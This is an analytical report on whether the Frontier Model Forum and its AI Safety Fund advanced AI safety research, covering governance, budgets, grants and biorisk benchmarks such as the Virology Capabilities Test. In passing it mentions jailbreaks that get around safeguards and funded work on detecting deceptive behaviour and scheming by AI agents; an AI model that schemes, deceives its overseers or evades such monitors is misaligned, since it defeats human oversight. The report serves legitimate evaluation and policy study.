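# How far the Frontier Model Forum delivered on advancing AI safety research

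## What the Forum promised in 2023 and who runs it

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit funded and governed by the largest developers of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on July 26, 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It deals mainly with severe risks to public safety, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Specialists from the member companies meet in standing topic groups called workstreams. Many of the Forum's publications are issue briefs, short papers that set out terms, practices or points of agreement among the members. The Forum also helped create the AI Safety Fund (the Fund), which pays outside researchers and started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from the four founding companies and philanthropic donors.

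The founders gave the Forum four objectives and put AI safety research first. AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to test for and prevent that harm. The Forum launched more than three years ago, which is long enough to compare what it promised with what followed.

### The first objective

In a joint announcement published by Anthropic (2023), the four companies said the Forum would advance safety research, identify best practices for developing and deploying AI, share knowledge about risks with governments, academics, civil society and other companies, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The research was meant to promote responsible development of frontier models, minimize risks, and "enable independent, standardized evaluations ...".

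The founders' promise to "enable" independent, standardized safety evaluations is the main reason the Forum is hard to judge. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Others are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The companies did not define "independent" or "standardized". On the ordinary meaning of the words, an evaluation is independent if someone outside the developer designs it or carries it out, and standardized if every model faces the same test under the same conditions. A third-party assessment, in which an outsider checks a model or a developer's safety practices, is independent but may not be standardized, because each assessor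 can use a different method. The word "enable" commits the Forum to making such evaluations possible but leaves open who would run them.

The Forum also revised its definition of "frontier model". In 2023 the founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excluded every model that existed at the time. The current version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum made this definition broad so that more companies than the one or two in the lead could take part.

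### What was due in the first year

The founders named three areas of work for the first twelve months: best practices, safety research, and information-sharing among companies and governments. Under research, as Anthropic and the other founders put it, the Forum would identify the most important open questions and coordinate work on them. They gave six examples of areas, without explaining them:

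- Adversarial robustness: whether a model keeps behaving properly when someone designs inputs to make it fail, as with the "jailbreak" prompts that get around safeguards.
- Mechanistic interpretability: the attempt to work out, from the computations inside a neural network, how it arrives at its outputs.
- Scalable oversight: ways for people to supervise AI on tasks that are too difficult or too numerous for them to check directly.
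- Independent research access: arrangements that let researchers outside the companies study the models closely.
- Emergent behaviors: abilities or tendencies that appear in a model although nobody set out to train them.
- Anomaly detection: methods for noticing when a model, or the way someone is using it, departs from the normal pattern.

Unlike the others, independent research access is more a condition for research than a field of research. The companies control it, since they decide who may examine an unreleased model or look inside a released one.

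The founders' most concrete promise was that the Forum would concentrate at first on building and sharing a "public library" of benchmarks and other technical tests for frontier models. Anyone can check whether such a library exists. The promise to coordinate research is much harder to check, because the founders set no budget, number of projects or deadline beyond "the coming year". The money for outside research came three months later, with the Fund.

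### How the wording changed

Within about a year, the Forum had rearranged its aims. Its progress update of August 29, 2024 described its mission as identifying best practices, supporting scientific research and sharing information, in that order. The list no longer included the objective about climate change and cancer. In September 2024, the second aim on its *Our mission* page was to "advance independent research and science of frontier AI safety". By December 2025, the second of three mandates in its *Annual Report* for fiscal 2024-2025 was to "advance the science of frontier AI safety and security", which dropped the word "independent" and added security.

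Listing research second of three does not prove that it had become less important, since organizations often tidy up their mission statements. The Forum also did not drop its original promise. In November 2026, its home page still named "independent, standardized evaluations" as something its research would enable, a few paragraphs below a newer list of mandates that also includes "independent research". The annual report uses the same phrase to describe the Fund's purpose. So it is fair to judge the Forum by its 2023 wording.

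The narrower scope probably matters more than the order of the list. The 2023 research areas covered much of AI safety, including basic questions about how models work and how people can supervise them. The current mandates center on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks. Research on those threats can serve the first objective well, especially the part about evaluations, but it does little for mechanistic interpretability.

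### Members, board and director

At first, a company could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety and was willing to contribute to joint work. The later criteria, listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, require more evidence. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Developers usually do this in a frontier AI framework, a written policy that says which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. A member must also have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and must commit to at least three years of financial support for the Forum. In line with the Forum's first objective, it must show that it supports safety research, including third-party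 evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. When Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, the Forum said that both had shown a record of building safety measures into their development process, but it did not publish the evidence.

Each member company appoints one director. In the annual report of December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum named these six:

| Director | Post at the member company |
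|---|---|
| Nicole Foster | Director, global AI/ML, Amazon Web Services |
| Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs, Anthropic |
| Owen Larter | Senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance, Meta |
| Natasha Crampton | Vice president and chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft |
| Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy, OpenAI |

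Most of these posts are in policy or public affairs, and none involves leading a research team. That is normal for a trade body, and the Forum is legally close to one. It has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business leagues, though it says it does not lobby. Still, the people who oversee its research mandate all work for the companies whose models that research would test.

The 2023 plan included a partial remedy. The founders said that "over the coming months" they would set up an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide the Forum's strategy. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), published that December, executive director Chris Meserole wrote that the Forum would announce the board in 2024. In May 2024 the Forum still promised a board on its *Our purpose* page, and in September 2024 it described a future "global advisory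 board" there, with leaders from academia and civil society. By September 2026 it had removed that description. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists its news back to its launch, has no announcement of an advisory board, and the annual report does not mention one. The Forum might have consulted a group of advisers privately, but most likely it never formed the board, which was the only standing body in the founders' plan with room for outsiders.

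Meserole, the Forum's executive director, has run it since October 2023, after leading work on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) is the executive director's testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on June 4, 2026.

### The budget

The Forum's own finances are small. The figures in the annual report are brief enough to give in full:

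| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating revenue | $2 million | $3 million |
| Share of spending on programs | 55% | 61% |
| Share on administration | 42% | 35% |
| Share on development | 3% | 4% |

The Forum's tax return confirms the revenue for the earlier year, July 2023 to June 2024, which the annual report calls fiscal 2024 and the return calls fiscal 2023. The return, republished on Siviq, a website that carries the filings of US non-profits, shows revenue of $2,001,096, all but $1,096 of it from membership dues. The $3 million figure for fiscal 2025 comes only from the annual report. Both totals fit a flat fee of $500,000 a year per company, with four members paying in the first year and six in the second, but neither document gives the fee.

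The annual report doesn't say how much the Forum spent, but the return puts first-year spending at $1,026,420, about half of revenue. If the annual report's percentages apply to that sum, programs cost roughly $565,000 and administration about $430,000. Pay and benefits came to $401,888, legal fees to $202,278 and advertising to $165,105. High overheads are unsurprising in a start-up year. Meserole arrived in October 2023, and the Forum hired its next employee in March 2024. The directors worked an average of one hour a week, without pay from the Forum. Under programs, the return describes best practices, issue briefs, working groups and workstreams. The Forum had no laboratory and hardly any staff, so new research that year had to come from the member companies or from people the Fund paid.

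These first-year accounts include none of the Fund's money. The return lists zero contributions received and zero grants paid, as expected, since an outside body, the Meridian Institute (Meridian), was running the Fund at the time. The $3 million for fiscal 2025 almost certainly excludes the Fund too, because the Forum describes its own income as fees from its members and took over the Fund only after Meridian announced in June 2025, just as the fiscal year ended, that it was closing. The two budgets need separate treatment because the Forum's accounts leave out nearly all the money that went to outside research, and counting the Fund as part of the Forum's budget would overstate what the member companies pay, since philanthropists gave some of it.

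### Four questions

"Advancing AI safety research" is too vague to test directly, but it can be split into four questions answerable with evidence.

1. Was the money paid out? The amounts, dates and recipients of the Fund's grants can settle this, along with how long researchers had to wait.
2. Did it produce useful research? A grant can end in a paper that nobody uses. Better evidence would be a finding that changed what people in the field believed, or a test that developers and governments adopted.
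3. Did the Forum produce research of its own? An issue brief that records what six companies already do can be valuable, but it differs from a new experiment or a new method. The promises to coordinate research and to build a public library belong under this question.
4. Do independent, standardized evaluations now exist because of it? Here there are two things to establish, whether such evaluations exist and whether the Forum or the Fund had much to do with it. Governments, universities and other non-profits have also been building tests for frontier models, and some of those tests would exist if the four companies had never founded the Forum.

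## The AI Safety Fund: its money, its grants and who controls it

The Forum now puts the Fund's size at $12 million. By the end of 2025, after more than two years, the Fund had awarded a little over $9.2 million, roughly three-quarters of that amount. Researchers who answered its open calls waited about ten months for the results, and during that time the Forum took over running the Fund from an outside administrator.

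### Donors and a slow start

The four founding companies announced the Fund on October 25, 2023, in a joint statement published in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). They described the roughly $10 million as initial funding and said they expected more from other partners. The statement listed four philanthropic donors, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk. According to a footnote, the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed any money. It probably did give, since the Forum's later donor lists include it. Those lists also name Schmidt Sciences in place of Schmidt. The Forum has not broken the total down by donor in any of its main accounts of the Fund, so outsiders can't tell how much came from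 the companies.

The companies wanted the Fund to pay mainly for new safety evaluations and for better red teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful capabilities or outputs. They also presented it as part of keeping a promise they had already made to the White House that year, to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

They expected to issue a call for proposals "within the next few months" and to make grants soon afterwards. Grants started in April 2024, but without an open call. Meridian's announcement, in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, described the recipients as "solicited grantees", meaning the Fund had approached them. Nobody else could compete for the first $4 million, though inviting applicants is a reasonable way to start quickly and spares researchers from writing proposals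 that fail. The first open call came on November 18, 2024, almost thirteen months after the launch.

### What the open calls asked for

Meridian opened two requests for proposals (RFPs) that day, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity. A month later Meridian opened a third, the fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and on ways to authenticate AI-generated media.

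| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | AI agents and synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 18, 2024 | November 18, 2024 | December 16, 2024 |
| Closed | January 20, 2025 | January 20, 2025 | January 31, 2025 |
| Grant size | $350,000 to $600,000 | $350,000 to $600,000 | Up to $500,000 |
| Maximum length | One year | One year | One year |
| What projects could study | Frontier models, their applications and related tools | Frontier models and their deployed versions | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

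Academic labs, non-profits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could all apply. For cybersecurity, Meridian wanted benchmarks and uplift studies of whether models can find and exploit new vulnerabilities or automate a whole chain of attacks. The uplift studies needed participants who represented the relevant backgrounds and skills, and robust comparison groups, such as people with ordinary internet access or an expert coach. Without such groups, researchers can credit an AI model with help that a search engine would have given just as well.

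The biosecurity call covered several ways a model might help an attacker, such as hiding parts of a weapons project from laboratories unwittingly working on it, or operating specialized biological design software. Meridian also asked for two kinds of safeguard: unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, and tamper resistance for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

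The call on agents includes several of the research areas that the founders named in 2023, among them scalable oversight, emergent behaviors and anomaly detection. None of the three calls lists mechanistic interpretability as an example. Meridian welcomed other relevant topics, so researchers in that field could have applied, but they had little reason to think the money was meant for them.

Meridian listed eight selection criteria but did not say how much weight each carried: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. "Impact" meant practical use in real settings. "Peer review" required applicants to explain how they would get feedback from other researchers and how the wider field would validate their findings. "Ethics" required a plan for handling dangerous discoveries, including unexpected ones. "Accessibility" meant open-source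 release by default, with a written justification for any restriction. Applicants without a track record could still apply if their project was well scoped, ideally with named expert advisers.

These criteria are sensible for a program meant to produce usable tests, but they and the one-year limit are less suited to basic research. A team can build a benchmark in a year, but it is unlikely to develop a new theory of how to supervise AI systems in that time.

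Every applicant also had to be eligible under the Fund's conflict-of-interest policy. Meridian linked to the policy in the calls but did not explain there which ties to a donor company would disqualify an applicant.

### The restriction to deployed models

In April 2024 Meridian stated that the Fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of frontier models, and it kept a similar condition in the calls on cybersecurity and agents. There is a practical case for this, since outsiders can generally study a deployed model with the same access that customers have, and their results concern models that people use.

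The restriction means that research starts late. If an outside team finds a dangerous capability in a deployed model, the public already has that model. The restriction excludes tests of models before release, tests of models that companies use only internally, and experiments on small models built for research, which can be cheaper to run and easier to analyze. The Fund could not have gained access to unreleased models with money alone, but its donors included the four companies that could have granted it.

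The biosecurity call was looser. It allowed work on applications, on biological design tools (some of which are not frontier models), and on making open-weight models harder to misuse.

### Who received the grants

The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. The grants covered biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behavior by AI. Meridian had promised to publish the recipients' names on the Fund's website in July 2024. In its later accounts, the Forum names only two grantees whose work predates the second round: SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and Nemesys Insights, a research company. Both appear in the Forum's June 2025 post *Latest from the FMF*. Each had built a benchmark for biological risks.

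The second round is much better documented. The Forum awarded the grants in November 2025 and listed all 11 recipients on December 11 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum did not sort the projects by field, so the grouping here is based on their titles.

| Field | Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | Detecting dangerous proteins that mimic known ones |
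| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biological risks |
| Biosecurity (probably) | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed by AI |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | How well people do security work with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| Cybersecurity (probably) | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study on "ICS", most likely industrial control systems |
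| AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by agents from their outward behavior |
| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute | Oversight of networks of agents |
| AI agents | SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of interacting agents |
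| General | FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and what adversaries can do |

The Forum listed synthetic content among the round's subjects, but none of the project titles mentions watermarks or other ways to authenticate media. One of the projects with a broader title may cover synthetic content.

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights received grants in both rounds, so the 23 grants went to at most 21 organizations. Repeat grants are understandable in a field with few specialists, and both groups had finished their earlier projects. But these grants left less money for newcomers, even though the fund had set out to expand the field.

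The Forum received over 100 proposals for the second round, and 11 succeeded, which is at most about one in nine. Meridian had initially hoped to fund eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity alone, but the final 11 also had to cover agents and synthetic media. A shortage of applicants clearly did not hold the Fund back, though the number of good proposals is unknown.

As of August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds of grants and no new call for proposals. The Forum said on the page that it would spend the rest of the fund's money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks".

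### The gap in the totals

The first round averaged about $333,000 per grant and the second about $473,000. Together, the two rounds made 23 grants totaling $9.2 million, an average of $400,000 each. The second-round and combined averages are slight underestimates because the Forum gives the second total only as "more than $5.2 million". It has not published the amount of any single grant.

Two other figures in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report are harder to reconcile with that sum. The Forum calls the Fund a $12 million initiative, which leaves about $2.8 million outside the two rounds. Meserole wrote in the opening letter that the Forum had "allocated more than $10m" through its partnership with the Fund, which exceeds the announced grants by at least about $800,000.

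Some of the gap is money still to be spent, since the Forum refers to remaining funds. Some may have covered Meridian's costs as administrator. Some may also have gone to a laboratory study that the Forum announced in June 2025 and funds jointly with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit devoted to preventing pandemics. The study tests whether an AI model helps novices complete a multi-step biological procedure. But the Forum's annual report mentions "direct funding to grantees" separately from the Fund, so the money for the study may have come from another budget. Nothing here suggests that money has gone missing. A one-page account of donations, grants, running costs and the balance would explain the gap, but the annual report doesn't include one.

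### Whether the Fund is too small

Philanthropists gave part of the $12 million, so the four founding companies gave less than $3 million each on average, or less than about $1 million a year over the three years since the launch.

That is very little for companies of this size. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula, then a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, and Tlaie, a fellow at the non-profit SaferAI, suggested that companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. They estimated that this spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. A single company at the bottom of that range would contribute almost as much as the whole AI Safety Fund has raised. Three million dollars is about 0.016% of $19 billion, compared with the proposed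 0.05%. The comparison is loose, because capital spending pays largely for buildings and equipment rather than research, and because Koivula and Tlaie wanted their fund to pay for assessments of companies' models. But no plausible adjustment would make $3 million a significant expense for these companies.

Other funders have also given more money. Jaan Tallinn, one of the Fund's own donors, expected to distribute $19.86 million in a single round in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That round had a much wider remit, including policy groups, a journalism fellowship and an institute that promotes new cities. It still overlapped with the Fund, giving Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio between $250,000 and $400,000 each. Most of Tallinn's grants were for general support, which recipients can spend as they see fit,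 whereas the Fund pays for specific projects.

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is the closer comparison. It has £27 million, around three times as much as the Fund, and has chosen 60 projects from over 800 applications. It funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and draws on mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The Fund mostly pays for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the two programs complement each other more than they compete.

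Several Forum members help pay for the Alignment Project. Its backers include Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and Granted AI (2026), a service that tracks grants, reported that Microsoft had joined and that OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million. OpenAI's contribution is worth more than $7 million, which is more than twice the most it could have paid into the Fund under an equal split. The Fund therefore understates what the companies spend on outside research. OpenAI's contribution also suggests that when it wanted to make a larger gift, it did so outside the Forum.

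The best defense of the Fund's size is that $10 million was a lot for the field in 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, had paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over the previous sixteen months. Not all of that went to AI safety. So the companies promised about as much as an established funder had spent in well over a year, and in much larger grants.

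The Fund's grants also compare well in size with those in ordinary science. In an essay published by UC Riverside (2025), researchers accused OpenAI of "grantwashing" over a different program, which offered $5,000 to $100,000 for studies of AI and mental health. They contrasted those sums with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research project grant of $642,918 in 2024. The Fund's average grant of $400,000 is smaller than that median, but enough to pay a small team for a year.

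The Fund was a respectable size for its launch date, but it lost much of the advantage of being early because it awarded more than half of its money in November 2025. By then, larger programs already existed, and the models that applicants had proposed to study in January were nearly a year older.

Early press coverage offers little help in judging any of this. The trade publication Mobile World Live, for example, reported the launch in October 2023 without assessing the amount. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a rival grant-maker, responded to the launch in *The case for independent AI safety funding*, but focused more on who was paying. It argued that AI companies have reasons to play down catastrophic risks and to prefer solutions that help their business, and that outside researchers need funders who will back dissent. It also thought the AI Safety Fund was too narrow, since it concentrated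 on red teaming and dangerous capabilities while industry neglected work such as alignment theory and interpretability on small models. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Tallinn also supports, had an interest in the argument because it was raising money for itself. The AI Safety Fund's later grants partly answer the criticism about breadth. The projects on overseeing agents go beyond dangerous capabilities, but none of the 11 titles suggests work on interpretability or alignment theory.

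### Control before and after the transfer

Meridian, a non-profit consultancy founded in 1997, worked mostly on issues such as climate, food and public health, and had no AI models of its own to protect. In its 2024 calls for proposals, Meridian wrote that the Fund "is independent of its funders" and that critical views of those funders would not prevent a proposal from winning a grant.

The separation was never complete. The founders had planned an advisory committee for Meridian that would include experts from AI companies, independent experts and people with grantmaking experience. In its launch notice, which Granted AI reproduces, Meridian promised to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's members. There was good reason to consult company experts, who know things about frontier models that few outsiders do. But the founders did not explain how much influence the committee would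 have over individual grants, or whether its company members would step aside when a proposal concerned their own models.

Meridian then ran out of money. The Forum dates the closure announcement to June 2025, but the Meridian Institute (2025) notice is dated May 12. Meridian blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for US non-profits, and planned to finish winding down by the end of September. No one has attributed the failure to the Fund's own performance. Meridian failed less than four months after the Fund's last call for proposals closed, while more than 100 proposals were awaiting an answer.

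The Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. According to a notice on an unofficial copy of the Fund's website, it was chosen for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to emerging priorities. Both are advantages in choosing useful projects, but a critic would object to them because of who sits on the Forum's board. Meridian had been looking for other organizations to take on some of its projects, so a more neutral organization could conceivably have taken the Fund. The Forum has not said whether anyone considered that option.

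It is unclear who chose the winners of the second round. The Forum wrote that it had "awarded" the grants after a "rigorous review process", but didn't name the reviewers. Meridian's evaluators may have finished scoring the proposals before the closure and left the Forum to sign the contracts. The notice on the copied website is consistent with this, since it said only that the Forum would announce the outcomes. Or the Forum may have chosen the winners itself between June and November.

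The AI Safety Fund no longer has an outside administrator, which was one of its safeguards under Meridian. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the Fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime", but the page now says the Forum manages it directly. The other safeguards are in doubt. The Forum doesn't repeat the conflict-of-interest policy or the promise about critical views in its December 2025 announcement or on the current page, and it doesn't mention the advisory committee in either, though it may have kept all three without advertising them. The policy and the promise probably still covered second-round applicants, who had applied under them.

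The list of winners shows no sign of favoritism. It includes no member company, and several of the projects look for failures that would embarrass a developer, such as scheming by its agents. This is somewhat reassuring, but the list doesn't show which proposals the reviewers rejected or why. All the projects are technical because the calls for proposals asked for technical work, so their focus isn't evidence of interference.

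Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Forum to expand the Fund and have an independent non-profit run it, partly because competitors who pool money can face antitrust problems. They cited Meridian's management as the precedent, but Meridian was already closing when they published on July 31, 2025. The Forum now decides which bottlenecks are urgent enough for the remaining money, and it has not said how outsiders can apply for it.

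## What the funded research found

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum describes finished work from two of the Fund's 23 grants. Each produced a benchmark for biological risks. Several leading developers have adopted the Virology Capabilities Test, which is now close to a shared standard. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark covers more of the steps toward an attack but has had much less visible use.

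### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether AI models can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Much of what working virologists know is not in textbooks, and past attempts to make biological weapons often failed partly because the people involved lacked that expertise. SecureBio researcher Seth Donoughe described this concern to Chow in an interview for the April 2025 TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC also worked on the study.

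According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts checked and edited each question in a double-blind review. The team then dropped every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

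Each question describes an experiment and lists four to ten statements about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. This helps explain why 36 expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions from the areas they considered their strongest.

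Models passed that average quickly. The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from tests that SecureBio ran before the models' wider release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes its testing of the later model. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench web page that tracks results on the test.

| Model | Score | Share of the virologists it outscored | Source |
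|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | Not given | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | All | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% | All | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55.8% | Not given | OpenAI |

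Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Its release came two months before the Fund made its first grants, so AI had passed this mark before the test that could detect it existed.

### What a high score means

A high score shows that a model is good at finding the answer experts agree on. Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data covers the whole field, while any one virologist knows only part of it. Using such a model would be like asking many experienced colleagues for advice.

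The test doesn't measure danger directly. It covers standard methods that scientists use for beneficial research, and anyone asking its questions must already know enough to describe the problem. SecureBio accepts the second point but says that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they need expert advice. That is plausible, but the test provides no evidence for it because it doesn't involve carrying out experiments.

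GPT-6 Astra did less well against experts on another test of the same skill in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI gave it 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, adapted from a FutureHouse set, and asked for short written answers rather than multiple choice. Astra scored 41.4%, well below the 54% that marked the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with PhDs. The gap between the two results may partly reflect that recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one, but the tests also used different questions and experts.

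No one has established how scores relate to actual risk, either. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's account of its own year, called this an open question. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, took a similar view, arguing that benchmarks nearly always miss many real-world complexities, even when they are built to capture practical skill. Uplift studies in real laboratories would be better evidence, and OpenAI says in its card that such studies could change its assessment of Astra.

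The test is also becoming somewhat less useful as models improve. OpenAI uses a score of 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among the virologists, as one of its warning signs that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Every model in the table scores higher than that, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between recent models. The answer key also becomes harder to trust when a model outscores all the experts. SecureBio had already noticed a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and it is not obvious who should decide which answer is right.

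The problem is common to the field. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate how well each question separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer do so, though a harder group still does. Scores on the virology test are still rising, so it probably has some questions of this harder kind.

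### How developers use the test

Developers report the test in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The Astra card lists it, as does OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card of May 2026. Chow reported that Anthropic was including results in its cards by April 2025. Mueller and Donoughe write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in system cards or risk policies. They don't say which company cited which test, and they don't name Amazon or Microsoft, the Forum's other two members.

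This test is the best evidence that a Fund grant led to a standardized evaluation. Outsiders wrote the questions, and competing companies use them. The Fund paid only for research on deployed models, but the test has since been used on unreleased ones. In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters for biological content turned off.

The scores are less standardized than the questions, however. OpenAI publishes a second figure for Astra, 63.1%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer because a model that refuses might know the answer. When SecureBio corrects for refusals, it leaves the refused questions out. Astra would score roughly 60% by that method, assuming each refusal originally scored zero. SecureBio also publishes separate scores for the questions without images. Readers who compare headline numbers from different reports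 could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

It is harder to tell whether the findings made models safer. SecureBio and its partners sent their results to the major developers months before publication. According to Chow, xAI responded with a risk policy that mentioned possible safeguards for virology questions, and OpenAI said it had added protections against biological misuse to its newest models. Anthropic reported its scores without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment. OpenAI may well have planned its protections anyway, but the study at least gave the companies a specific result to respond to.

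### How much credit the Fund deserves

The Forum lists the virology test as the work of a Fund grantee but hasn't said how much of the cost the grant covered. SecureBio has several other sources of income, and Mueller and Donoughe mention a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and fees from developers that license its evaluations. They don't say which money paid for the test. The partner institutions also contributed staff. The public record therefore shows only that the Fund helped pay for the test.

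They also report several grants from the Forum, which they call the "Foundation Model Forum", for research on AI agents, security work and follow-up to earlier pilot studies. These grants cover more than SecureBio's single project in the second round, which fits the Forum's statement that it funds some researchers directly, outside the Fund.

The Forum's help in distributing the test may have mattered as much as the money. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Other philanthropists could have paid SecureBio, but few organizations could have shared the test with competing developers so easily. The dataset isn't public, but the Forum says it is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on biological risks from AI.

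### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

SecureBio tests one kind of expertise in depth, whereas Nemesys Insights' Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark covers every stage of a possible attack, including the decision to attempt one and the effort to avoid detection. Nemesys Insights and its partner, Frontier Design Group, described the work in three papers in December 2025.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) asked ten biosecurity experts to help divide a bacterial attack into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might have. The team included non-experts because less skilled attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. Removing duplicates,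 easy questions and questions about terrorism in general left 1,361.

To turn these into prompts for a model, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, gathered more than 7,000 candidates through web-based prompt writing, red-teaming exercises and a search of existing benchmarks. They kept 1,010. One condition for keeping a prompt was that ordinary search tools could not easily answer it, so that a good answer from a model would suggest uplift beyond what the web offers.

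*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports the only published results, from a pilot on one open-source model left unnamed for safety reasons. Fifteen experts rated 942 answers and found them accurate, averaging 7.3 out of 10, but often incomplete, averaging 4.8. About 10% of answers passed the lower of two warning thresholds that combined accuracy, completeness and hazard, and 1% passed the higher one. The model refused only 8.1% of prompts, but the team had deliberately presented them in ways that made refusals less likely. The team concluded that the model currently poses a relatively low biosecurity risk.

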